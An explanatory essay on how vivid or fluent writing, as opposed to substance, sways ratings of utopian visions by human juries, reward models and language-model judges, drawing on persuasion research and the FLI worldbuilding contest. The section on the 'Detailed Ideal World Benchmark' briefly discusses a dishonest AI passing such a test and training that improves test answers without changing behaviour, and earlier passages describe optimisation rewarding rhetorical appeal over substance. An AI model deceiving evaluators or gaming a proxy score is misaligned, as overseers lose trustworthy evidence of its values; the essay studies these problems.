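# Rhetorical appeal versus substance when rating written visions of the future

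## How written visions of the future are rated

A written vision of the future is an essay, story or short summary that describes a future world and presents it as desirable. The genre is older than Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), which gave it its usual name, but the practice of scoring such texts is newer. The scores come from contest juries, visitors to ranking websites and language models used as judges. The people who set up these ratings generally want to know how good the described world would be. But a score also depends on how well the text is written, and it is impossible to separate the two influences from the score alone.

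Take an invented town called Ansel. Here is a plain description of it:

> In 2060 the coastal town of Ansel runs on tidal power, and its residents work about twenty hours a week. An elected council decides what the town's machines do, and any resident can call a vote to switch them off. Most people live to about 95.

And here is Ansel again:

> It is 2060, and the tide that comes in twice a day powers every lamp in Ansel and heats the kitchens. The work week is twenty hours. The machines do what the elected council asks, and one raised hand is enough to call a vote on switching them off. At ninety-five, people still walk down to the shore to watch the water.

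Readers have one good reason to score the lyrical version higher. It describes people walking to the shore at ninety-five, who are presumably in good health, whereas the plain version mentions only their age. This extra information about the town may deserve a point. If the plain version also said "in good health", any remaining gap in scores would come from the wording.

Readers of either passage can judge the town, the writing, and the odds that anything like Ansel will ever exist. They can easily rate one of these highly and another poorly. Ansel may be a lovely place with no route to it from the present, and visions in this genre often leave out the route. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers proposals for life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as a human at every task. It concludes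 that positive visions "tend to lack a theory of transition" in that they describe the end state and skip the dangerous period in which people would have to reach it.

The *substance* of a vision is how good the world would be for those living in it, how plausible it is, and how much of it the author has specified. Both the town and the odds of reaching it are part of the substance. *Appeal* is the part of a rating that would change if someone described the same world in different words. The obvious way to measure it is with a style-only rewrite, which keeps the content and changes the presentation. The second Ansel passage is an attempt at one that falls slightly short.

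Ratings also contain noise, which is variation that depends on who is rating and when. A score is roughly substance plus appeal plus noise. Of the two unwanted parts, appeal is harder to remove, because averaging many ratings reduces noise but not appeal. If fifty people rate the lyrical Ansel, the harsh and generous scores will mostly cancel out, but the sentence about the sea lighting the lamps can raise all fifty. This split is a simplification, because some differences between raters are hard to call noise. People who disagree about whether a twenty-hour week is a blessing will still disagree however many of them vote.

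### Turning an impression into a number

The simplest method is to have judges give a mark, either overall or on each of several criteria. Iowa State University's *Orientation Workshop Slides* (2024), for a contest in imagining futures shaped by AI, include a rubric that awards a world description up to 40 points. Judges consider how it handles AI, how "thoroughly and creatively" it fills in the required sections, how original its ideas are and how well its parts fit together. The rubric has no criterion for whether anyone would want to live in that world, and "thoroughly and creatively" combines content and, in part, style in a single mark. In a University of Illinois ideas contest, judges score "Compelling Communication" as its own criterion, alongside novelty and feasibility. They can therefore credit the prose separately, though their admiration for it may still affect the other scores.

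When a question has no answer key, researchers usually check ratings against a careful person's opinion. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has built a dataset of 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, and colleagues rated some a second time. Anthropic tests a model by how closely its ratings match the human ones.

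Marks on a scale have a familiar weakness, which is that one judge's 7 is another judge's 5. Pairwise comparison gets around it: the rater sees two texts and picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a ranking, people often use Elo scores, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. All texts start with the same score. Before each comparison the two current scores imply a forecast, namely that text A beats text B with probability

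1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400)).

A text rated 1600 should beat one rated 1500 about 64% of the time. After each comparison, points move from the loser to the winner, and more move if the result was unexpected. With a common step size of 32, about 12 points move if the higher-rated text wins and about 20 if the lower-rated one does. The scores are purely relative, so the best of ten poor visions still ranks first with a respectable score.

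The rater can also be a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare texts, known as an LLM judge. It receives one text or a pair, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score or a choice within seconds. This costs far less than a jury. It is less clear how well LLM judges do on questions whose answers nobody can look up. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal experienced researchers had preferred. They also estimated how accurately experienced researchers do the same task, so that the models' results can be compared with human ones. Research proposals differ from visions of the future, but judging either means assessing something that does not exist yet from a written description. Researchers have also measured how much LLM judges favour certain styles when the content stays the same.

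To build a reward model, developers collect many human choices between pairs of texts and train a model on them to score any single text. The usual training rule has the same form as Elo's. It sets the probability that people prefer text A to text B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the model's score, and training adjusts r to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The training data contain only texts and choices, not the worlds the texts describe. If lyrical versions of towns like Ansel regularly won, lyrical wording will raise the score, whether or not the raters meant to reward it.

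A misleading score does limited damage if people only read it, but they often act on it. In best-of-n selection, someone produces *n* candidate texts and keeps the one with the highest score, much as a contest jury picks from its entries. In training, developers adjust the model that writes the visions (the generator) so that its later texts score higher. In both cases the score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and the process favors anything that raises it, including rhetorical appeal. The harm depends on how much appeal varies among the candidates compared with substance.

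### A contest with human judges

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, opened a contest for imagined worlds set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of AGI. According to the institute's *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, a world had to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with a list of ground rules, which excluded major wars and kept the United States, the European Union and China in an uneasy balance of power. The institute's *Worldbuilding competition* describes the worlds as believable and internally consistent, but not necessarily the most likely future. It reports 144 teams and 20 finalists.

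Much of the entry form concerned substance. Teams had to supply two events and one data point for each year from 2022 to 2045, and judges would count gaps in the timeline against them. Teams also had to answer specific questions, such as how their world had kept AGI under control and how long its richest 1% and poorest 20% lived. But they also had to submit two short stories about a day in someone's life, and a piece of art, music or video to bring the world to life through "vivid visual and/or auditory storytelling". The announcement assigns no points to any of these parts, so a judge could in principle let a moving story make up for a thin timeline.

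The organisers of the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest wanted vivid entries. In the institute's podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), Aguirre calls a really good world an evocative one, where "you feel like, ah, I could be in that". He argues that concrete writing, besides being entertaining, forces the author to specify more of the world. Someone writing abstractly can simply say that the future has self-driving cars, but someone who has to put a character into one must decide who owns the car, what happens if the passenger has been drinking, and whether the car spies on its occupants. On this account, appeal and substance rise together. That seems right about how authors work, but it helps judges less, since a writer can also describe the car's leather seats at length without settling any of those questions.

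A jury was to pick the 20 finalists within a month. The public would then have a month to vote and comment, and the jury would use that feedback to rank the finalists. In *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Wagner, himself a contestant, recommends one world for its "professional, sensible" feeling and another for its pessimistic realism about institutions. He adds that the second has a beautifully written story and an accompanying musical piece. These are all good reasons to recommend reading an entry, but only some of them bear on whether the world it describes would be good.

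Even the plausibility requirement depended on who was judging. One commenter on the announcement expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and concluded that no story could be both plausible and consistent with the ground rules. One of the organisers replied that they had aimed for a scenario that was interesting "but not too interesting", and that a rapid takeoff was not guaranteed. Two conscientious judges who disagreed in this way would score the same timeline very differently, however well it was written.

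### A language model as judge

*UtopiaBench*, online by March 2026, proposes a benchmark (a standard test with a public ranking, as used in AI testing) for posts about futures that are good, specific and plausible. Its author, whose demonstration site carries the name Niels Rolf, is motivated by the idea that visions can be partly self-fulfilling. The author argues that AI companies could not raise the money they do without a widely shared belief that transformative AI is coming, and that people concerned with AI safety have written many detailed scenarios of failure but lack a shared picture of success. Few texts meet all three criteria, so the author hopes to collect visions that do better on one without doing worse on the others.

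The author asked Claude to build a basic version, which ranks posts by Elo score on the three criteria. People can vote, and Claude Opus 4.5 automatically scores new submissions. At the time of the post, "Machines of Loving Grace" ranked first. It is a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about what powerful AI could do for health, poverty and peace. The author disagreed with the result and did not consider the essay a great vision of utopia. The author was also dissatisfied with the AI voting and the list of submissions.

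One first place proves little, because the essay may have won for its prose, because the competition was weak, or because it is famous and Opus 4.5 was trained on it and on praise for it. The judge was also made by the company whose chief executive wrote the essay, a conflict of interest that nobody in the comment thread mentions. Entering a version with the same content but different prose in the same ranking would show how much the prose contributed, but nobody in the thread reports trying this.

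The commenters mostly argued about substance. One wanted to disqualify the essay because it cheerfully depicts a world after the problems are solved and deliberately leaves out how anyone solved them. This commenter thought a valid entry should at least try to explain how AI came to be safe and how the world avoided extreme concentrations of power, and should date its events so that holes in the plot are easy to see. Someone who seems to be the essay's author replied that the real fault was making claims about separate areas of life without assembling them into a coherent future. The reply also suggested flagging which posts discuss the path, and the critic accepted that. Another commenter rejected the demand for a path, arguing that a convincing case for preferring one plausible future to another is already useful for planning. So three thoughtful readers disagreed about what the criteria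 should reward before any question of style came up. Rewarding visions for being "specific" is also awkward. Some visions in the survey of post-AGI futures deliberately name only conditions, such as a right to leave any community, because their proponents doubt that anyone yet knows what to aim for, and a rater looking for detail will mark them down for that caution.

One commenter wrote that they "very much don't think you want to be using an LLM" for the scoring. The author was open to switching the AI votes off, explaining that they were there to get the ranking started and should not dominate once more than a few humans had voted, but were "potentially" just "a source of noise". A consistent bias would be worse than noise. Random errors in Opus 4.5's votes would average out over many votes, but if the model consistently prefers a certain kind of prose, more of its votes would make the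 ranking look more reliable without correcting that bias.

A different commenter suggested improving the AI judge by steering it towards honesty and credulity so that it takes each text at face value, by having it rate the society without knowing which member it would be, or by having it rate from several perspectives. Changing the perspective might well reveal people who would lose out but whom a text glosses over. Credulity could easily backfire, because it would make the judge easier to mislead with a flattering description.

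The most radical objection in the thread is that authors describe worlds that are interesting to read about rather than the best worlds. A commenter argued that if future engineers can edit the reward circuits of any mind, as many utopian stories assume, the best outcome is to rewire every mind for permanent bliss. The variety of games, friendships and adventures in highly rated stories would then serve no purpose. Authors include it, on this view, because minds sitting in bliss until the end of the universe do not make "a very interesting read". Anyone who thinks a good life consists of more than pleasant feeling, as many philosophers do, will reject the conclusion about bliss. It is harder to dismiss the point that worlds that make dull reading start at a disadvantage in any comparison of texts, however good they would be for the people in them. Rewriting only the style would not reveal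 this disadvantage, because the dullness is in the content.

### The case for letting only humans judge

*Detailed Ideal World Benchmark*, a forum post from early 2025, proposes rating visions of the future to learn about the AI that writes them. In the test, an AI plays an all-powerful superintelligence and says what ideal world it would build, either by describing that world or by working towards it step by step from the present. The post reports no results.

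The test would ask for details because, in a short answer, an AI can promise to make the world a happy place without deciding what counts as a happy place or as a person. It would also present the AI with good and bad moral arguments, framed in the same way. One example of a bad argument is that any being capable of arguing for its own equal rights deserves them, that the simplest such being is a small AI, and that humans should make way for small AIs because they use far fewer resources. An AI would end up with a terrible world if it accepted this argument, or if it refused every argument it heard.

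A commenter doubted that the test would resist deception any better than asking "What are your goals?" The author granted that a very dishonest AI would pass, but defended the test for an honest AI whose values are only somewhat off. The author compared this to choosing a human to hold absolute power. In a few short paragraphs, all the candidates would talk about making people happy and caring for the weak, and it would take longer answers to show that some of them mean something else by happiness. The author therefore considered a bad ideal world in the role-play strong evidence of a bad one in reality, but thought a good one might or might not carry over.

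The proposal rules out LLM judges for the same reason. It assumes that an AI would consider some awful worlds good, and an AI judge might share the blind spot of the AI it is judging. The author also advises running the test before anyone trains models to describe good ideal worlds, since such training might improve their test answers without changing their behaviour outside the test.

The post suggests that human evaluators score how bad a world is by the probability of extinction they would accept to avoid it. Health economists use a similar method, the standard gamble, to value states of illness. Suppose an evaluator is indifferent between living in the AI's world for certain and a lottery with a 30% chance of extinction and a 70% chance of a good future. If extinction is worth 0 and the good future is worth 1, the AI's world is worth 0.7. The post does not specify the alternative to extinction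 in the lottery, and the score means little without it. The scale also stops at 100%, so it cannot rank worlds that are worse than extinction. Still, unlike an Elo score, it measures each world against a fixed standard, and it makes the evaluator think about the stakes first. However, the evaluator knows the world only through the AI's account of it, so a more beautifully written account of the same world could lower the 30%.

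## How vivid and fluent writing changes human ratings

The two descriptions of Ansel differ in several ways. The lyrical one gives the reader things to picture, such as the raised hand that is enough to call a vote. Its sentences have a rhythm, and it hints at a story about growing old by the sea. Psychologists have studied these features one at a time, mostly in adverts, health warnings and news stories. They have usually measured whether the text persuaded readers, which is not quite the same as measuring how readers rate a vision. Only a handful of studies have used descriptions of future societies, and their results do not always agree with those of the older studies.

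### Vivid wording

Most researchers use a definition by the psychologists Nisbett and Ross, who call information vivid if it is emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, and close to the reader in time, space or the senses. The usual explanation for its influence is that people recall vivid information easily, and they give extra weight to whatever they recall easily when they make a judgment.

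Taylor and Thompson (1982), in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, reviewed the laboratory experiments and found little support for the idea that vivid messages are more persuasive. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, quote their verdict that the effect is "weak if existent at all". Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson (1988) then suggested why almost everyone believes in it anyway. In their two experiments, people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive, but the vivid messages changed their attitudes no more than dull ones did. This matters for contests because jurors score the text, and vividness did affect how people judged the text.

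Blondé and Girandola's own meta-analysis is more favourable to vividness. They pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, each comparing a vivid message with a dull one. The vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and intentions by 0.39. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. With a difference of 0.31, a random reader of the vivid version is more favourable than a random reader of the dull one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Without the outlying studies, the effects fall to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions.

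The smaller pair of estimates is probably closer to the truth. In the meta-analysis, the small experiments fall mostly on one side of the average, as one would expect if small studies that found nothing went unpublished. Blondé and Girandola consider this kind of bias unlikely because the formal test was not significant, but it came close (p = 0.07 for attitudes).

They also found that vividness helped more when the topic was positive than when it was negative. Utopias are a very positive topic, but this finding is only weak evidence that vividness has a large effect on how people rate them, because every experiment coded as positive was about selling something. A colourful soft-drink advert is very different from a description of how people should live. Many of the experiments also added photographs or personal testimony instead of changing the wording. Among those that compared concrete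 with abstract wording, three fairly large ones found effects of about 0.3, one with 33 participants found no effect, and one found a clear effect in the opposite direction.

In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) made messages on two social issues seem incidental, so participants had no particular reason to concentrate. People remembered less of the vivid versions and found them less convincing, by 0.46 standard deviations in the later meta-analysis. The colourful language, picturesque examples and provocative metaphors seem to have distracted them from the content. Someone skimming entries on a ranking website is in much the same position, though a juror working through a rubric probably is not.

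*Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) proposes that vividness affects judgment through the information it brings to mind, so its effect depends on how favourable that information is. This could explain why studies of vividness have produced conflicting results. Kisielius and Sternthal's earlier experiments, in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, supported this account. For example, a vivid description of a pleasant beach brings other pleasant beaches to mind, but a vivid description of communal childcare may remind readers of neighbours they would not trust with a child.

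Asking people to imagine themselves in a situation is closely related to writing vividly. *From Mentally Doing to Actually Doing* (Ceylan, Diehl and Wood, 2023) combined 237 effect sizes from 40,705 people who had imagined using a product or doing something else consumers are supposed to enjoy. Imagining it had a positive effect on how they responded, but this effect was also small.

### Ease of reading

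People tend to mistake ease of reading, which psychologists call fluency, for a quality of what they are reading. Repetition, for example, increases fluency, and people judge a statement they have seen before as more likely to be true than a new one. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) estimated this effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations in their meta-analysis, *The Truth About the Truth*. A famous vision, or one built from familiar phrases, may therefore seem more plausible than an unfamiliar one that is equally plausible.

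*Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)* (McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, 2000) tested whether rhyme makes a saying seem more accurate. The researchers collected little-known rhyming sayings, such as "woes unite foes", and wrote versions that kept the meaning but not the rhyme, such as "woes unite enemies". Participants rated how accurately each saying described human behaviour, and the rhyming versions scored nearly a point higher on a nine-point scale. When the researchers told participants to separate the wording from the claim, most of this advantage disappeared, so people can apparently correct for rhyme once someone points it out. Good rhythm over two pages is much harder to notice and discount than a rhyme.

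A more literary version can be less fluent, which can lower its ratings. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms, and readers became less willing to admit the applicants. Rare words and long sentences may make a vision more vivid but less fluent, and the two effects could cancel out. The lyrical Ansel mostly avoids this problem, because its words are as short as those in the plain version.

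### Absorption in a story

The Future of Life Institute's contest asked for stories as well as timelines, and many studies have examined how stories affect readers. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) calls the feeling of being lost in a story "transportation" and introduces a questionnaire to measure it. In its best-known experiments, participants read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed expressed beliefs more consistent with the story, including that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made no real difference.

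They also asked readers to circle anything in the text that rang false, and absorbed readers circled less. If the same is true of jurors, one who is enjoying an entry will overlook some of the flaws in its timeline, and the plausibility score will rise along with the others. But the evidence is partly correlational. People differ in how absorbed they get, and someone who already fears psychiatric patients may be more easily absorbed by a story about a dangerous one.

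Estimates of how much stories persuade vary widely with what the stories are compared to. Braddock and Dillard (2016) compared people who had read a persuasive story with people who had read nothing on the subject, and found correlations of around 0.2 with beliefs, attitudes and intentions. Stories can therefore persuade, but a dry report might too. For this reason, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) leave that meta-analysis out of *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* and use one that compares stories with non-narrative messages. Across its 34 studies and 9,330 participants, the average correlation is 0.067, or about 0.13 standard deviations. This is the relevant figure for visions, since every entrant submits something. It suggests that putting a world into a story makes only a small difference on average, though a story that absorbs its reader may do more.

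### Detail that makes an event seem likelier

Adding detail to a forecast cannot make it more probable. The chance that A and B both happen is never greater than the chance of B alone, because B happens whenever both do. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge the combination to be more probable, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

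One of their experiments used 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in 1982. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

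A vision of the future works in a similar way. Many readers would find "A cheap heart drug arrived in 2041, and most people in Ansel now live to about 95" more convincing than "Most people in Ansel live to about 95", even though it is strictly less probable. Their reaction is partly reasonable, because naming a route shows that at least one exists, and a reader who hadn't thought of any may raise their estimate of the result's probability. But it is a mistake to rate the result by that specific route as more likely than the result by any route. A year-by-year timeline gives readers many chances to make this mistake.

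The fallacy weakens when people think in frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made far fewer errors when asked how many of 100 people fitted each description than when asked for percentages. Raters of visions usually see only one version of each world and judge it on an overall impression. These conditions are closer to those in which the analysts made the error.

### Expressive lecturers and empty lectures

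Experiments on persuasion rarely ask people to grade what they have read or heard. Students routinely grade their teachers, though, and research on lecturing provides the closest early test of how delivery and content compare in their effects on ratings.

For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly hired an actor and coached him to give a charming talk on game theory in medical education that was full of contradictions and invented words. He was introduced as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert on the mathematics of human behaviour. The 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, educators and other professionals who watched, one group live and two on video, gave mostly favourable feedback. But the study had no comparison lecture, so it could not show what the same people would have thought of a dull talk or a sound one.

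Ware and Williams (1975) recorded six lectures, with an expressive and a flat delivery at each of three levels of content, and showed them to 207 students. Expressive delivery raised the ratings and largely hid the differences in content, which students noticed more readily when the delivery was flat. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry (1982) reviewed the experiments that followed and found that expressiveness had a large effect on ratings but a small one on how much students learned. The amount of content had a small effect on ratings and a much larger one on learning.

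Later critics accepted that charm raises ratings but disputed what this means. Marsh and Ware (1982) reanalysed the data with separate scores for different aspects of teaching. When students had an incentive to learn the material, expressiveness mainly raised the score for enthusiasm, as it should, and content raised the scores for knowledge and organisation. Without the incentive, expressiveness affected all the scores. Peer and Babad (2014) showed the original video to new audiences and got favourable ratings again, but when they asked viewers directly whether they had learned anything, most did not think so. The favourable ratings reflected the viewers' enjoyment of the lecture, because the form had few questions about anything else.

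A lecturer's voice and gestures are not prose, so we can learn little about written visions from the sizes of these effects. The tendency for a judgment on one criterion to influence judgments on others, known as the halo effect, is more relevant. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a paper on how people rate AI responses, traces it to work by Thorndike in 1920. In a well-known later demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson showed each of 118 students one of two interviews with the same lecturer, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold one found them irritating, although his face and accent were the same in both. They generally denied that liking him had affected these judgments. The separate mark for communication in the University of Illinois contest does not rule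 out a halo effect.

Asking raters what moved them will not settle the matter either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* notes, drawing on a paper by Nisbett and Wilson, that people explain their judgments with theories about what ought to have influenced them, and that these theories go wrong when the real influence is not obvious. This makes the results of *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) hard to interpret. In that study, people who had met AI-generated versions of their future selves rated several kinds of vividness. Logical reasoning averaged 5.85 and meaning and purpose 5.70, ahead of visual realism at 5.33 and emotional resonance at 5.01. The scores suggest that people care more about whether a future makes sense than about how it feels, but raters may say a text made sense because it was fluent.

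### Whole utopias that nobody loves

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky collected visions of utopia from existing writing, added some of his own, and surveyed several hundred people online. No utopia averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale, which suggests that describing a world with many attractive features isn't enough to earn a very high rating. According to *What if AI development goes well*, a later forum post, the poll asked which of the worlds people would most like to live in, so respondents were at least asked to judge the substance.

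The winner was a utopia of freedom. Its central rule is "If you aren't interfering with someone else's life, you can do whatever you want", and technology lets everyone afford whatever they want. It ends with the statement that everyone feels happy, wealthy and fulfilled, with strong friendships. It has no scenery or named characters. Its prose is closer to the plain Ansel than to the lyrical one, which would be surprising if vividness drove the scores.

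The happy ending is one sentence long and explains nothing, so it would be useful to know how much it raised the ratings. A version that did not mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment reportedly still came third. Most of the appeal must therefore lie in the freedom, or in the abundance that the text still implies. The other leading utopias reportedly also stressed that nobody goes without. The ranks alone do not show how much the happy ending mattered, because a fall from first to third could reflect a large or a tiny drop in the average score.

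Karnofsky's utopia centered on government "performed horribly", although his respondents were overwhelmingly on the political left. He thinks detailed utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because it is hard to describe many people living very different lives, and alien because they lack familiar things that readers value but can't list. His example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's 1948 novel about a planned community where people work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. Each sentence of a summary sounds to him like an improvement on ordinary life, but he pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. His impression gets worse when he reads that the community raises children collectively and frowns on saying thank you.

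This fits Kisielius and Sternthal's account fairly well, since the details make the world easier to picture, and the picture is unpleasant. It also fits the scores for single features. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each averaged 4.5 or more, while every complete utopia scored below 4. Readers can endorse an end to hunger while imagining the rest of their lives unchanged. A complete description changes the rest too, and each new custom gives someone a reason to object.

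Some of that gap may come from the difference between the questions. Almost everyone asked to rate "no hunger" thinks it would be good, but someone rating a whole world has to weigh up everything in it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* draws the same distinction between surveys about attributes in general and tasks in which people rate a particular text, and warns that different features can influence the two. So a gap between 4.5 and something under 4 does not show that each added sentence lowers a description's rating.

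People also want different utopias. *Profiles of an Ideal Society* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2022) studied samples from Australia, China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that most people's utopias fell into four kinds: modern and green, primitivist, futurist, and religious. A paragraph on orbital cities will appeal to futurists but not to primitivists. A text can avoid choosing one kind by staying abstract or by letting the people in its world choose. Karnofsky describes a waiting room with four doors, each leading to a different utopia, and finds it more satisfying than any of the four utopias.

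He concludes that utopias sound unappealing because of how descriptions work, and that the worlds themselves could be fine. He points out that a description of today's world would probably have horrified most people a thousand years ago, even though today's world is probably much better than theirs. If he is right, the way descriptions work can make a rating too low, just as charming prose can make it too high, and honest writers who give many specifics will have their ratings lowered most. But the survey cannot confirm this, because its utopias differed in both content and wording, and respondents who rejected a government-run utopia may have understood it perfectly well.

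### The same future as a report and as a letter

The closest thing to a controlled test is a climate study, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026). It showed American parents two versions of 2050, one in which the public had supported a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. A control group read both futures as short bulleted status reports. A second group read them as letters from a stranger living in 2050, and a third as letters from their own child, using the child's name and home town. GPT-4 wrote the letters. The analysis covers the 1,654 parents who opened both futures.

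In the report on the good future, previously barren areas "are now thriving forests". In the letters, the writer has just been hiking in a former dustbowl now full of butterflies and birdsong, and the child mentions getting married under trees that were not yet saplings in the parent's time. The letters acknowledge that the transition was hard and that things still aren't perfect. They also explain more of the politics, including a 2030 agreement between governments to cut military spending and plant forests with the money. The comparison therefore tests the combined effect of vividness, personal voice, storytelling and some extra content.

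| Average rating (1 to 7) | Report | Stranger's letter | Child's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is the good future? | 6.26 | 6.47 | 6.46 |
| How likely is the good future? | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.40 |
| How bad or good is the bad future? | 1.73 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| Empathy with people in 2050 | 5.28 | 5.90 | 5.81 |

The letters made the good future seem better by about 0.2 points (about 0.2 standard deviations) and less likely by 0.3 to 0.4 points (also about 0.2 standard deviations). In a contest that weighted goodness and likelihood equally, the plain report would have come slightly ahead, with an average of 5.48 against 5.38 and 5.43 for the letters. The letters had their largest effect on empathy and no detectable effect on support for the policies or on donations to a reforestation charity.

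The rise in goodness ratings could be slightly understated, because a report that already scores 6.26 out of 7 leaves little room for improvement. It could also be overstated, because parents who found the letters silly may have left early. Readers of the letters were less likely to open both futures. If the three groups began at equal size, about 82% of the control group were included in the analysis, compared with only 64% and 59% of the letter groups. Powdthavee and colleagues did not plan this analysis of the ratings in advance and treat it as exploratory.

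The drop in likelihood is surprising because Tversky and Kahneman's analysts found an outcome more likely when it came with a cause. The researchers suggest that presenting several contrasting futures may undermine belief in the good one, but this can't fully explain the drop because the control group read both futures too. The particular cause may matter. People expect superpowers to fall out over an invasion, but they don't expect governments to unite to cut their armies and plant trees, so a letter that mentions this may remind readers how much would have to go right. The tone may also have made the future less believable, since the letters are full of cheerful exclamations that sound like an advert, and parents rated the child's letter only 4.55 out of 7 for realism. The study did not measure trust or perceived authenticity, so it can't separate these explanations.

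Oddly, participants' ratings of how vividly they could imagine people in 2050 were almost the same in all three groups. The 0.2 points may therefore come more from sympathy for the letter writer than from the letters making the future more vivid.

### Pictures and slogans

Pictures seem better than letters at changing what people support. In *AI-Generated Visuals of Car-Free US Cities Help Improve Support for Sustainable Policies*, Dubey and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to redraw familiar kinds of American streets without cars. People who saw the redrawn streets were more supportive of a sustainable transport policy. Making the idea concrete may have helped because a car-free street is a small change to a known place and doesn't change the viewer's job, family or religion. It is close to what Karnofsky calls a conservative utopia (his simplest example is today's world without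 cancer). The pictures also show details that a sentence about removing cars leaves out, such as where the trees and benches would go, so some of the added support is a response to substance.

*A (Blurry) Vision of the Future* (Carton, Murphy and Clark, 2014) tested what makes business leaders' very short visions of the future effective. It compared the vision statements of 151 hospitals with how their heart patients fared, and included an experiment in which 62 groups of employees designed toys. Groups performed best when the vision contained many concrete images and only a few abstract values, but most leaders do the reverse. The proposed explanation is that people who share a mental picture of the goal can coordinate their work towards it. This doesn't require anyone to find the goal more desirable, so the study is good evidence that imagery makes a vision useful but weak evidence that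 imagery makes it score higher.

### The size of the advantage

O'Keefe and Hoeken's reanalysis of meta-analyses gives a sense of how much wording matters. It covers 30 choices that the writer of a persuasive message faces, with data from 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The averages below are correlations, where 0 means the choice makes no difference. Doubling a small correlation gives the approximate effect in standard deviations. The last column shows where the result of a new study would probably fall.

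| Choice | Studies | Average effect | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence or less | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| Strong arguments or weak ones | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| Vivid or dull | 37 | 0.150 | −0.168 to 0.440 |
| Metaphor or literal wording | 91 | 0.070 | −0.119 to 0.254 |
| Story or no story | 34 | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Rhetorical questions or statements | 18 | 0.059 | −0.103 to 0.218 |
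| Intense or mild language | 15 | 0.018 | −0.195 to 0.230 |

The amount of evidence and the strength of the arguments matter more than any of the stylistic choices here. But vividness matters almost as much as argument strength, which is worrying because the vivid message usually makes the same case as the dull one. The effects vary widely, and for 28 of the 30 choices the range includes both positive and negative values. Making a message more vivid usually helps a little, but it sometimes hurts.

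A fair guess is that lyrical prose in a vision like Ansel raises ratings of how good the town would be by about 0.2 standard deviations, since the letters experiment and the trimmed vividness figure both suggest an effect of about that size. Ratings of the text itself probably rise by more, based on Collins and colleagues and the lecture studies, and ratings on any vaguely worded criterion will reflect some of that increase. It is unclear whether the style would raise or lower plausibility ratings. Familiar phrasing and a believable cause should raise them, while a gushing tone or an unlikely political miracle should lower them. Concrete detail is most likely to lower them when it prescribes how everyone lives, and least likely to when it changes one thing in a world the reader already knows.

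An advantage of 0.2 standard deviations matters when two entries are close in quality, though it is negligible between a wonderful world and a dreadful one. If fifty people rate a text on the seven-point scale from the letters experiment, chance typically moves their average by about 0.15 points, which is less than the 0.2 points the letters gained. If an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations carried over to pairwise votes, the better-written of two equally good worlds would win about 56% of the time and settle about 40 Elo points ahead.

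## How language-model judges respond to style when content is fixed

Most experiments on people, including the one with the letters from 2050, change more than the wording. Style is easier to isolate with an LLM judge, because it can rate a dozen style-only rewrites of the same text, each with no memory of the others. The best tests of this kind use research ideas, scientific papers and short stories, so their results apply only partly to utopias.

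Suppose a text consists of substance S and style T, and J is the judge's score. The effect of rewriting it in another style T′ is

J(S, T′) − J(S, T).

A judge that ignores style should give nearly the same score to a text and to a rewrite that keeps its content but changes its style. But judges often score the same text differently on a second reading, so one difference in scores proves little. Any rewrite also changes some words, so the test needs a neutral paraphrase for comparison. It must also include texts that differ in substance, because a judge that gives every text a 6 would otherwise pass.

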